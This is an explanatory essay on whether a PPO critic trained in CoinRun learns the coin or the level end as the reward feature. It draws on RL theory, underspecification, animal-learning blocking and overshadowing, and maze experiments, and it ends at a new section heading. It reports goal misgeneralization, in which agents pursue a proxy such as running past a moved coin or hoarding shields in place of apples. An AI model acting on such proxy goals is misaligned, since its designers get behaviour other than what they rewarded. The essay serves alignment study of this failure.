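# Whether a critic trained where proxy and reward coincide learns the true reward feature

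## What a critic predicts, and the problem of the coin and the level end

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using rewards. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Many agents consist of two neural networks, or one network with two outputs. The policy, or actor, chooses the actions. The critic, or value network, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. The training algorithm uses these estimates as a baseline for measuring whether an action was better or worse than usual.

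A critic learns from experience which situations lead to reward, but that experience can be ambiguous. In one version of the game CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by touching a coin that always lies at the far end of the level. A critic can predict this reward by detecting the coin, or by detecting the end of the level and ignoring the coin. The coin is the intended feature, which causes the reward, while the end of the level is a proxy feature, which accompanies the reward in training without causing it. The question is whether a critic trained this way comes to rely on the coin, the level end, or some mixture of the two, and how anyone could find out.

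### Reward, return and value

At each step t in reinforcement learning, the agent is in a state sₜ, chooses an action using its policy, and receives a reward rₜ. The policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from a given step is the sum of all rewards from then until the end of the episode (in a game, one attempt at a level), with a reward that arrives k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

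Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, define the value of a state as the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The step count starts at state s, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. The state that ends an episode has value zero because no reward follows it.

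Since the policy is part of this definition, the same state can have different values for different agents. The quantity is usually called on-policy value, the expected discounted reward if the agent keeps acting as its current policy does. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves around a small grid, choosing directions at random, and loses 1 point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives the agent 10 points when it leaves, but then moves it to a square on the bottom row, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. With γ = 0.9, the value of the first square is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than the 10-point reward. For an agent that bumped into the edge less often, the same square would have a higher value, although the reward would still be 10.

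That sum is an instance of the Bellman equation. For every state and every policy, the value of the state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Much of the training described below relies on this equation.

### How PPO trains a critic

The true values of states aren't available to train the critic, so the algorithm estimates them from the agent's experience. The simplest method is to run the policy, record the return that follows each visit to a state, and average those returns. With enough visits, the average converges to the state's value. But when the states are images, the agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so a neural network replaces the table of averages. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the recorded returns. This is regression, the same method a statistician would use to predict house prices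 from floor area.

Training on the full return means waiting for it, and returns vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the Bellman equation to train the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). The TD error, δₜ, is this target minus the critic's current output. Researchers call the method bootstrapping because the critic's estimate for the next state is part of the target for the current one.

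Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is an actor-critic method, meaning that it trains a policy and a critic side by side. It alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes of weight updates over the experience so gathered. Actions that led to more than the critic had predicted become more probable, and actions that led to less become less probable, with a limit on how much an update can gain by moving the policy far. The critic's own loss is a squared error:

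(V(sₜ) − target)²

The target can take several forms. In *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) it is the one-step TD target given above. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe a more general version, in which a number λ between 0 and 1 mixes short and long looks ahead:

target = V(sₜ) + δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

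At λ = 0 only the one-step target remains. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the full observed return as the target. PPO computes the targets first and holds them fixed while it updates the critic.

Suppose a new critic outputs 0 everywhere and the agent reaches a reward of 10 by chance. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the state just before the reward gets a target of 10. The state one step before that state gets about 9.5, and the state twenty steps before it gets about 3.5, although the full return from there is 9.8. In later rounds, the critic already outputs nearly 10 for states close to the reward, which raises the targets for earlier states. In this way, value spreads backwards from the reward to the start of the level.

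The critic is trained on one target number for each state. It receives an image and outputs an estimate, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to the target. The loss doesn't specify what earned the reward. The rule that a coin gives a reward of 10 is in the game's code, but the critic receives only images paired with values such as 10, 9.99 and 9.98. An image classifier that learns to recognize coins has an easier task, because a person has labeled the images that contain one.

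### The rules of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. A program generates each level from a random seed, varying the number, length and height of its sections and the frequency of obstacles, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on its character, which shows only the surrounding part of the level. An episode ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

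The game later became part of Procgen, a suite of sixteen such environments. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, give the best possible score in Procgen's CoinRun as 10. They also trained policies on blanked-out images, and these scored 5 in CoinRun. So an agent that sees nothing can collect the coin in about half of all levels, which is possible only because the coin's position is so predictable.

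The version most relevant to critics is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ends the episode, so the agent never stands at the end of a training level with the coin already gone. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, using PPO with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. The policy and the critic were small networks on top of a shared convolutional network that processes the image.

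The coin is the only reward in the game, so if the agent is certain to touch it on its k-th step from now, the value of its state is 10 × 0.999ᵏ⁻¹. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, depending on difficulty, so the value at the start is between about 9.5 and 6.1 for an agent that never dies. Any risk of dying lowers it. The training code rescales rewards, so the network's raw outputs are on a different scale, but states can still be compared. A CoinRun critic in effect estimates the chance that the agent will finish the level, with a small deduction for the time it will take.

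Many current methods for training language models have no critic, as Wei and colleagues and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, both report, but a milder form of the coin problem can appear in those that do. Li and colleagues trained a critic to predict whether a written solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct. Long solutions are more often wrong, so length is of some use in predicting correctness. But the critic's score also fell with length among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43). The critic gave weight to length itself even though such data often includes long correct solutions and short wrong ones, whereas in CoinRun training the coin is always at the end of the level.

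### Three meanings of "learning the feature"

The claim that a critic has learned the true reward feature can mean at least three things, and it may be true of a critic in one sense but false in another.

In the output sense, a critic responds to the coin if its output changes when the coin does. An experimenter can test this by taking an image from the game, adding or removing the coin while keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two outputs. The response is a matter of degree, since a change of 0.1 and a change of 9 both count. A critic that responds to the coin may also respond to the end wall.

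In the representation sense, a critic has learned the coin if its hidden layers, the stages of computation between the image and the final number, carry enough information for a simple classifier to tell whether a coin is in view. The critic's output may not depend on that information. In an agent like that of Langosco and colleagues, where the policy and critic share most of their layers, the information might be there because it helps the policy choose actions.

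In the correctness sense, the critic's values stay correct on separating levels, where the coin and the level end are in different places. A value is correct if it matches the on-policy value. If an agent that always runs right is standing against the end wall with the coin far behind it, it will earn nothing more, so the correct value is 0 and a critic that tracks the level end is wrong by nearly 10 points. If the coin is directly in the agent's path and the wall is 150 steps further on, the correct value is close to 10. A critic that tracks only the distance to the wall gives about 8.6, a much smaller error, because a discount factor of 0.999 reduces the value only slightly over 150 steps. If the coin is on a high ledge that the agent runs beneath without jumping, the correct value is again 0, and a critic that output 10 when the coin appeared would be tracking the intended feature but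 making a bad prediction.

The correctness sense is the most demanding of the three. An agent about to touch a coin beside the end wall has a value of about 10, while an agent pressed against the same wall with the coin far behind it has a value of 0. A critic can get both values right only if its output responds to the coin. Its output can respond to the coin only if the hidden layers carry some trace of it, though that trace may be too diffuse for a simple classifier to find. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, a critic that added 5 points for a nearby coin and 5 for a nearby end wall would pass a test of the output sense and predict the reward at the end of every training level, but it would also assign 5 points to an end wall with no coin nearby, where the correct value is 0.

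All three senses are about the critic, but much of the published evidence on CoinRun is about behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents generally run past a coin placed somewhere other than the end of the level, which is a result about the policy. The critic has its own output and loss, so learning what it responds to takes a separate measurement, which they also made.

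## Why the training error cannot separate the coin from the level end

Training adjusts a critic to reduce its loss, which depends only on the critic's outputs for the states the agent visits. Two critics that give the same outputs for all of those states have the same loss, however much they differ on other states. When the coin always lies at the end of the level, a critic that tracks the coin and a critic that tracks the level end can give the same outputs for every visited state, and therefore have the same loss.

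### Equal outputs give equal losses

Call the two critics V₁ and V₂, and suppose that V₁(s) = V₂(s) for every state s the agent visits in training. If the target for a state is the full return, it comes from the game alone and doesn't depend on the critic. Both critics then have the same outputs and targets, so their squared errors are equal.

With TD learning, the target also contains the critic's estimate for the next state. The agent visits that state too, so V₁ and V₂ agree there, and if the episode ends instead, both targets use a value of zero. The targets are therefore still equal. PPO's mixed targets add up TD errors from visited states, so they are also equal for any λ. PPO uses the same TD errors to judge the agent's actions, so swapping one critic for the other wouldn't send the agent to new states where their values might differ.

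Longer training doesn't separate the two critics. Once both output the average target for every visited state, neither can reduce its training error any further.

Over all states, the Bellman equation has only one solution, the true value function. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that this solution is no longer unique when the data leave out steps that the policy would take. The paper's smallest example has two states, no reward, and a dataset containing a single step from the first state to the second. The true value of both states is 0, but for any number C, a critic that outputs C for the first state and C/γ for the second satisfies the equation exactly on that dataset.

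That example is about errors at states in the data. In CoinRun the agent gathers its own experience. Enough of it determines the values of the states the agent visits, but leaves undetermined the values of states it would reach only if someone moved the coin.

### Four critics with the same training error

Take a simplified CoinRun in which every training level lasts exactly 500 steps, the agent never dies, and the critic receives the whole level as input. With k steps to go, the correct value is 10 × 0.999ᵏ⁻¹. Four critics use this formula but count the steps differently:

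- The coin critic counts the steps to the coin, and outputs 0 if the level has no coin.
- The level-end critic counts the steps to the end wall.
- The coin-and-end critic counts the steps to a coin standing beside the end wall, and outputs 0 if there is no such place.
- The steps-remaining critic ignores both objects and subtracts the steps taken so far from 500.

| State | Return that follows | Coin | Level end | Coin and end together | Steps remaining |
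|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 500 steps to go | 6.07 | 6.07 | 6.07 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| Training: 250 steps to go | 7.79 | 7.79 | 7.79 | 7.79 | 7.79 |
| Training: 1 step to go, coin and end wall just ahead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not in training: halfway, coin 1 step ahead, end wall 250 steps away | 10 | 10 | 7.79 | 0 | 7.79 |
| Not in training: end wall 1 step ahead in a level of half the usual length, no coin | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.79 |

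All four critics have zero error on the training states. The error is also zero with TD targets. With 250 steps to go, the target is 0.999 times the value with 249 steps to go, or 0.999 × 7.80 = 7.79, which each critic already outputs. In the last two rows, each critic gives a different pair of predictions, and only the coin critic gets both right.

Neither of those last two states can occur in training. The coin is always at the end, and the agent can remove it only by touching it, which ends the episode. For an agent that stays at the end wall with no coin, the Bellman equation is V = 0 + γV, and only V = 0 satisfies it. The equation therefore gives the right value for a state that never occurs in training but occurs often in tests with a moved coin. The web page *CoinRun videos* shows an agent, trained with the coin only at the end, that runs to the end of such levels and collects nothing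 before time runs out.

A real CoinRun critic sees only part of the level at a time. For most of the level, neither the coin nor the end is visible, so the critic has to estimate the remaining time from other cues. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a real counterpart to the steps-remaining critic in an agent trained on only 100 levels. The critic's output rose smoothly as the agent advanced, and the researchers concluded that it had probably memorized how many steps were left in each level, using irrelevant background objects.

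Any weighted sum of the four critics' outputs is another critic that is correct on every training state, as long as the weights add up to 1. Some of the weights can be negative. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. One critic could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall that stands there. Another could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, even though the wall always accompanies the reward in training.

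The example is like one equation with two unknowns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same comparison for a general problem called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. For a CoinRun critic, held-out data would be new levels from the same generator. The coin is at the end of those levels too, so good predictions on them are no more evidence that the critic learned the coin than good predictions in training.

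D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best predictor has to use the wrong feature. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations that the rest of the photograph might not contain, so ignoring them could make predictions worse. In simplified CoinRun, a critic can ignore the level end without predicting any worse. The coin critic and its rivals are all among the best predictors.

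### Whether access to the reward helps

This may seem too pessimistic about critics. A critic learns from the reward itself, which the game gives only for the coin, whereas someone who watches an agent run to the end of a level has to guess its goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why it can fail. Representational unidentifiability arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer can't tell these reward functions apart. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two substantively different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer happens to watch.

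Amin and Singh's example of the experimental kind is an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations fit every move. The observer can decide between them by rearranging the walls and watching again. In one rearranged maze the agent's path shows that y is rewarding, and in another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead. Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can change the environment at will, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A single maze can leave the rewards very uncertain. In their simulations, with rewards of up to 10, the best of many estimates from one maze still had an error of more than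 5.

Access to the reward removes the representational problem for a critic, because doubling all its values or adding 3 to each would raise its loss. The experimental problem remains, because on every step that gives a reward of 10, the agent is at both the coin and the end of the level. If the designers changed the game to reward reaching the coin's usual place, whether or not a coin was there, the critic's training data would stay the same. Failed attempts don't separate the two either, since an agent that dies halfway has reached neither the coin nor the end, and one that dies just short of the coin is also just short of the end.

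Langosco and colleagues draw the same parallel with experimental unidentifiability, but for the goals a policy appears to pursue. The parallel also applies to critics because it requires only that no training state separates the two features.

Even data that separate the candidates may not be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a grid world where apples earned a point, collisions with monsters lost a point, and shields gave protection but no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though its training had included rewards for apples and never one for a shield. This result concerns a policy, which did well in training with either goal. A critic trained on ordinary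 CoinRun levels has less information for telling the two features apart, because its data contain no rewarded step with only the coin or only the level end.

### Accidental separations within ordinary levels

The coin and the level end don't always appear together in individual frames, though the argument so far assumes they do. Something like the end wall can appear in the middle of a level, and the coin can be out of sight when the wall is in view. These frames let the training error distinguish some proxies from the coin, but mostly crude ones.

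The crudest proxy is any wall that blocks the way to the right. CoinRun levels contain crates and platform sections of different heights, so the agent meets many such obstacles with most of the level still ahead. A critic that output 10 at each of them would have a high loss. Hilton and colleagues found separate features for short and long left-facing walls in the network they studied most closely, which was trained on a practically unlimited supply of levels. A critic with those features can ignore the short walls and still use the final wall as a proxy for reward.

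Distance travelled predicts value only roughly, because levels differ in length. After the first 50 steps, a 100-step level has a value of about 9.5, while a 500-step level has a value of about 6.4. A critic that used only distance travelled could not distinguish the two. A critic could still use distance as a rough guide and correct its estimate when the end came into view, or it could memorize the levels if there were few of them. In ordinary levels, being near the end always means being near the coin, so the training error does not penalize a critic for estimating how near the end is from any cues in the image.

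The agent comes from the left and the wall stands behind the coin, so the coin should come into view slightly before the wall. A critic that relied only on the wall would give too low a value for those few frames, so the training error slightly favours using the coin. But a critic could equally use the coin as an early sign that the end is near. It would then avoid the error in those frames and still output 10 at an end wall with no coin.

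A hidden coin has the opposite effect. Hilton and colleagues describe an enemy that briefly hid a buzzsaw from view. If an enemy hid the coin in the same way, the image would show the end wall with no coin visible. The agent would still collect the coin a few steps later, so the target for that image would be close to 10. The image resembles the one that could expose a level-end critic, but its target agrees with that critic's prediction.

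Coin detectors also make mistakes. In one frame, the same network's value estimate rose from 95% to 98% of the maximum because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and the network misidentified it as a coin. The shape gave no reward, so training on such frames would reduce a critic's reliance on a rough match to the coin's colour and outline.

All these errors are small. In the toy example the end of the level is worth a rise of 2%, or 0.2 points out of 10, so a critic that misses it for one frame adds 0.04 to the squared error, compared with about 100 for an unexpected death just before the coin. More important, no accident produces a state in which the agent has reached the end, the coin is really gone and no reward follows. That state would be the strongest evidence against the level end as the reward feature.

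### What is left to decide between them

If a trained critic still relies more on one feature than the other, the cause must be inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner choose one function among several that fit its data equally well. The network's design, its initial weights and the way gradient descent changes them can all contribute. The equal-loss argument doesn't show whether this bias favours the level end or the coin, because the training error would be the same in either case.

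Chance may also affect which feature a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained identically except for the random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights, could rely on different shortcuts. If the choice in CoinRun were mostly chance, some agents would pursue the coin and others the level end. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, which suggests a systematic bias, at least in the policy. The critic is trained on a different loss, so its biases may differ.

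## How gradient descent divides credit between features that always occur together

The simplest critic that could use both the coin and the level end is a weighted sum of two numbers, one for each feature. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, gives both features a share of the prediction. The shares depend on how strongly each feature registers in the input and on the weights at the start of training. Psychologists found a similar division in animals that learn from two signals at once.

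### A critic with two weights

Let x_c be a number that measures how strongly the coin registers in the critic's input, and x_e the same for the level end. The critic's output is

V = w_c x_c + w_e x_e

The two features always appear together in training, so both are multiples of a single signal z, which is 1 just before the reward and 0 elsewhere: x_c = a z and x_e = b z. The strengths a and b represent availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. Availability is separate from how well a feature predicts the reward, which both features here do perfectly.

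Substituting gives V = (a w_c + b w_e) z. The training data therefore fix only the sum a w_c + b w_e, but gradient descent still arrives at one particular pair of weights. If δ is the target minus the output and η is the learning rate, each update at z = 1 adds ηδa to the coin's weight and ηδb to the level end's. Whatever the error, the two changes are in the ratio a to b. If both weights start at zero, the weights themselves stay in that ratio throughout, so w_c = ka and w_e = kb for some number k. Learning stops when the output reaches the target y, which happens when k(a² + b²) = y. The contributions to the output are then

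coin: a w_c = y · a² / (a² + b²)

level end: b w_e = y · b² / (a² + b²)

Strength counts twice, because a stronger feature has a faster-growing weight and each unit of that weight also adds more to the output. Suppose a = 1, b = 3 and the target is 10. With a learning rate of 0.05, each update halves the error:

| Update | Error before | Coin weight | Level-end weight | Coin's contribution | Level end's contribution | Output |
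|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.875 | 2.625 | 0.875 | 7.875 | 8.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The level end is three times as strong as the coin and gets nine times the credit. If an experimenter separates the two, the critic outputs 1 for the coin alone (the correct value is 10) and 9 for the level end alone (the correct value is 0), so it has learned the coin in the output sense, but only weakly.

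Of all the weight pairs that fit the data, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 10 for the pair (1, 3), about 11 for a critic that uses only the level end, and 100 for one that uses only the coin. The split between the features depends only on a and b, so with a = 3 and b = 1 the outputs would be 9 for the coin and 1 for the level end.

A TD target changes the error δ but not the ratio of the two updates, so the split stays the same as long as the features appear at the same moment. Adam, a variant of gradient descent used in many PPO programs, does change the split because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This cancels the difference in learning speed, so both weights end at 2.5 and the contributions are 2.5 and 7.5. The stronger feature still gets more credit, but in proportion to its strength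 rather than the square of its strength.

### A feature learned first keeps its credit

The features split the credit 1 to 9 when both weights start at zero. From any other start, ordinary gradient descent divides only the remaining error in that ratio. Suppose the coin already contributes 5 points when the two features begin to appear together, and the level end contributes nothing. The remaining error is 5, of which the coin gets 0.5 and the level end 4.5, so the final contributions are 5.5 and 4.5. If the coin already contributes all 10 points, the error is already zero and the level end gets nothing, even though it is the stronger feature. Likewise, a critic that already predicts the whole reward from the level end will never learn to use the coin from levels where the two coincide.

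The reason is that b w_c − a w_e keeps its initial value throughout training, since each update adds ηδab to both terms. This quantity measures how the critic divides its prediction between the features, and the data never constrain it. If the initial weights are random, so is its value, which is one reason two training runs with different seeds can end with different splits. Some training procedures add a penalty on large weights, which would slowly erase the influence of the initial weights, because a nonzero value of b w_c − a w_e increases the penalty without reducing the error.

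### Overshadowing and blocking

The update for the two-weight critic is the same as a rule from the study of animal learning. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed it for experiments in which an animal learns that a signal, such as a noise, predicts an event, such as food or a shock. In their model each signal has an associative strength, and every trial changes it:

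change in strength = salience × learning rate × (maximum strength − total strength of all signals present)

The bracket is the prediction error. It contains the total for all signals present, so a signal gains nothing on a trial where the others already predict the event. In the two-weight critic, each update changes the coin's contribution by a² × η × δ, so a² corresponds to salience. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes the model as having become one of the most influential in experimental psychology, and lists uses as different as verbal learning and human judgements of correlation.

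The two calculations above correspond to two effects that the rule accounts for, overshadowing and blocking. Overshadowing occurs when an animal trained on two signals together learns much less about the weaker one. Blocking occurs when earlier training on one signal prevents learning about a second signal added later. Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a report for a 1967 symposium, describes experiments on both. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. As the rats learned to expect the shock, they pressed less during the signal. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the rat almost stopped pressing.

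Pavlov had reported overshadowing in 1927, but some of his dogs had already been trained with the stronger signal, so Kamin repeated the test with untrained rats. After eight trials with a light and a faint 50-decibel noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light alone and 0.42 for the noise alone, which meant the rats had learned almost nothing about the noise. After sixteen trials with the light and an 80-decibel noise, the division was less uneven, with ratios of 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise.

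Overshadowing disappeared when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes. Rats then almost stopped pressing the bar during either signal, even the faint noise. That fits the rule less neatly, because the rule splits credit in the same proportions whatever the size of the target. But a larger target still makes the weak signal stronger, since a tenth of the credit is 4 points when the target is 40 and only 1 when it is 10. Pressing can't fall below zero, so both signals could have reached the limit of the measure while still differing in strength.

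To test blocking, Kamin gave one group of rats sixteen trials with the noise alone, then eight with the noise and light together. When he then presented the light alone, the ratio was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 in rats that had never had a shock after the light. In rats that had only the eight combined trials, it was 0.05. Blocking was still complete when Kamin greatly increased the number of combined trials. It was partial when the earlier training on the noise was incomplete, as in the calculation where the coin starts with 5 points.

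The trained rats pressed more on the first trial with the light added, before anything else had changed, which counted against Kamin's first suspicion that they didn't notice the light. Kamin then proposed that an animal learns only when the event surprises it. When the shock rose from 1 to 4 milliamperes at the start of the combined trials, blocking nearly vanished, and the light gave a ratio of 0.14. With the stronger shock throughout, the ratio was 0.36, so the change in the shock made the difference.

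Raising the reward partway through training would restart learning in the two-weight critic too, but it wouldn't separate the features. If the coin already contributed all 10 points and the reward rose to 20, gradient descent would assign 1 of the 10 new points to the coin and 9 to the level end, for final contributions of 11 and 9.

### Networks that also learn their features

In a deep network, training also changes the layers that extract the features, so the strengths a and b aren't fixed, and the division can become much more unequal. Suppose that each of the critic's two weights is the product of two smaller weights, one in each of two layers, and that all four smaller weights start at 0.1. Within each pair, the larger one weight is, the faster the other grows, so growth compounds, and it compounds faster for the stronger feature. With the same strengths of 1 and 3, the same target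 of 10 and very small steps, the coin's contribution ends at about 0.07 and the level end's at 9.93. Smaller initial weights would make the coin's contribution even smaller.

Research on image classifiers describes a related effect called gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a class of examples that all share one feature while only some have a second. The shared feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea from frequent features to strong ones in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Their classifiers use cross-entropy loss, so an example influences the weights less as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Once a fast-learned feature is enough to classify most examples, little gradient remains for learning other features.

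In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units separated two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points let the horizontal coordinate alone separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network used almost only that coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularization methods and a switch to Adam didn't change this.

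Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by a derivative. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i and zⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making one feature stronger weakens the network's learned response to the other. The proof covers two-class problems in which the features have unequal strengths and partly overlap across examples, and it assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

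The two-weight critic meets a similar condition. Raising b from 3 to 5 lowers the coin's contribution from 1 to 0.38. But the theorem doesn't cover CoinRun critics, which use squared error. It also defines features as separate directions of variation in the training examples, so a coin and a level end that never vary separately would count as one feature. The paper's remedy, a penalty on large outputs, suits classifiers better than critics because it would push a critic's values below the true returns.

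### Maze agents trained on combined features

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a large set of controlled experiments on how reinforcement learning agents divide credit between features. They used PPO to train agents in small mazes, each containing a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. For an agent trained only on red crosses, the goal's colour and shape are perfectly correlated, so either feature is enough to find it.

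Twelve agents each trained on a single goal, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, adding 96 agents. Further agents trained in mazes that also contained an object without a reward, bringing the total to 298. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

Brown and Young put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 test objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young then gave every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent,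 although training had not determined how they should choose between two objects.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. How much an agent relied on a feature also depended on which feature it was paired with, as in overshadowing. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

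Early training had lasting effects on agents trained in two stages. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained further value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This resembles blocking, and it occurred even though the cross was the strongest feature in the study.

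To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by just ten numbers, the vector w, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. A list φ marks which features an object has, and a matrix S describes how strongly each feature registers and how far training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is φ · Sw. The higher this value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. Training on a goal with features φ, without another object present, moves w from its earlier value w₀ to approximately

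w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here τ is a fitted constant, and learning about the goal stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The numerator is the gap between 1/τ and the goal's current value. The update closes this gap by moving w only along Sᵀφ, to the nearest point where the goal's value is 1/τ (a projection). Any part of w₀ that doesn't affect the goal's value stays the same, which is why early preferences persist.

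The two-weight critic is a special case of the formula. In that case, S has the strengths 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the goal has both features, and the target is 10. If w starts at zero, it ends at (1, 3).

Brown and Young's fitted matrix allows the same calculation for their agents. If learning starts from zero, a simplification, training on red crosses gives the cross shape 67% of the goal's value and red 33%, while training on red diamonds gives red 56%. If the agents train on red diamonds and then on red crosses, red ends with 75% of the red cross's value and the cross shape with 25%. The calculation therefore reproduces both the overshadowing and the blocking seen in the agents' behaviour.

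The method used one set of 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents and identified the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases. The evidence that order matters is weaker than the individual examples suggest. The full method had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 0.368 for random guessing. When Brown and Young fitted both versions only to agents with one stage and tested them on agents with two, the gap was wider, with errors of 0.185 for the full method and 0.202 for the version that ignored order. They also trained each agent with only one random seed and used a single network design.

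### From policies to critics

Brown and Young measured where the agents went, so their results are about policies. Each agent also had a critic, but the paper doesn't report which features the critic responded to. The policy and critic shared a convolutional network that turned the image into 512 numbers, and each had its own layer of weights on those numbers. The results apply to the critic only if its layer relied on colour and shape in roughly the same proportions as the policy's. The shared network makes this plausible, because if a cross has a large effect on the 512 numbers, both layers can easily use it. But the two layers learn from different losses, and a feature could help to predict the reward without helping to choose a direction.

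The critic would also have to add the values of separate features, as the formula does. A critic that responded only when an object was both red and cross-shaped, like the coin-and-end critic described earlier, would have no separate shares to measure. Researchers could test both conditions by showing the trained maze critics a red diamond or a blue cross and comparing the outputs with those for a red cross in the same place.

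The formula is exact for a linear critic with fixed features and squared error, with the return in place of 1/τ, whereas for policies it is an approximation with a fitted stopping point.

The greater difficulty is in moving from mazes to CoinRun. In a maze, the policy needs to locate the goal to move towards it, and the critic needs to locate it to estimate how many steps remain. In CoinRun, a policy can do well by running right and avoiding obstacles, without detecting either the coin or the end wall. But the critic predicts better if it can tell when the reward is near, and detecting either object helps with that. A CoinRun policy that runs past the coin is therefore weak evidence about how much credit its critic gives the coin.

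## Whether a preference for simple features favours the coin

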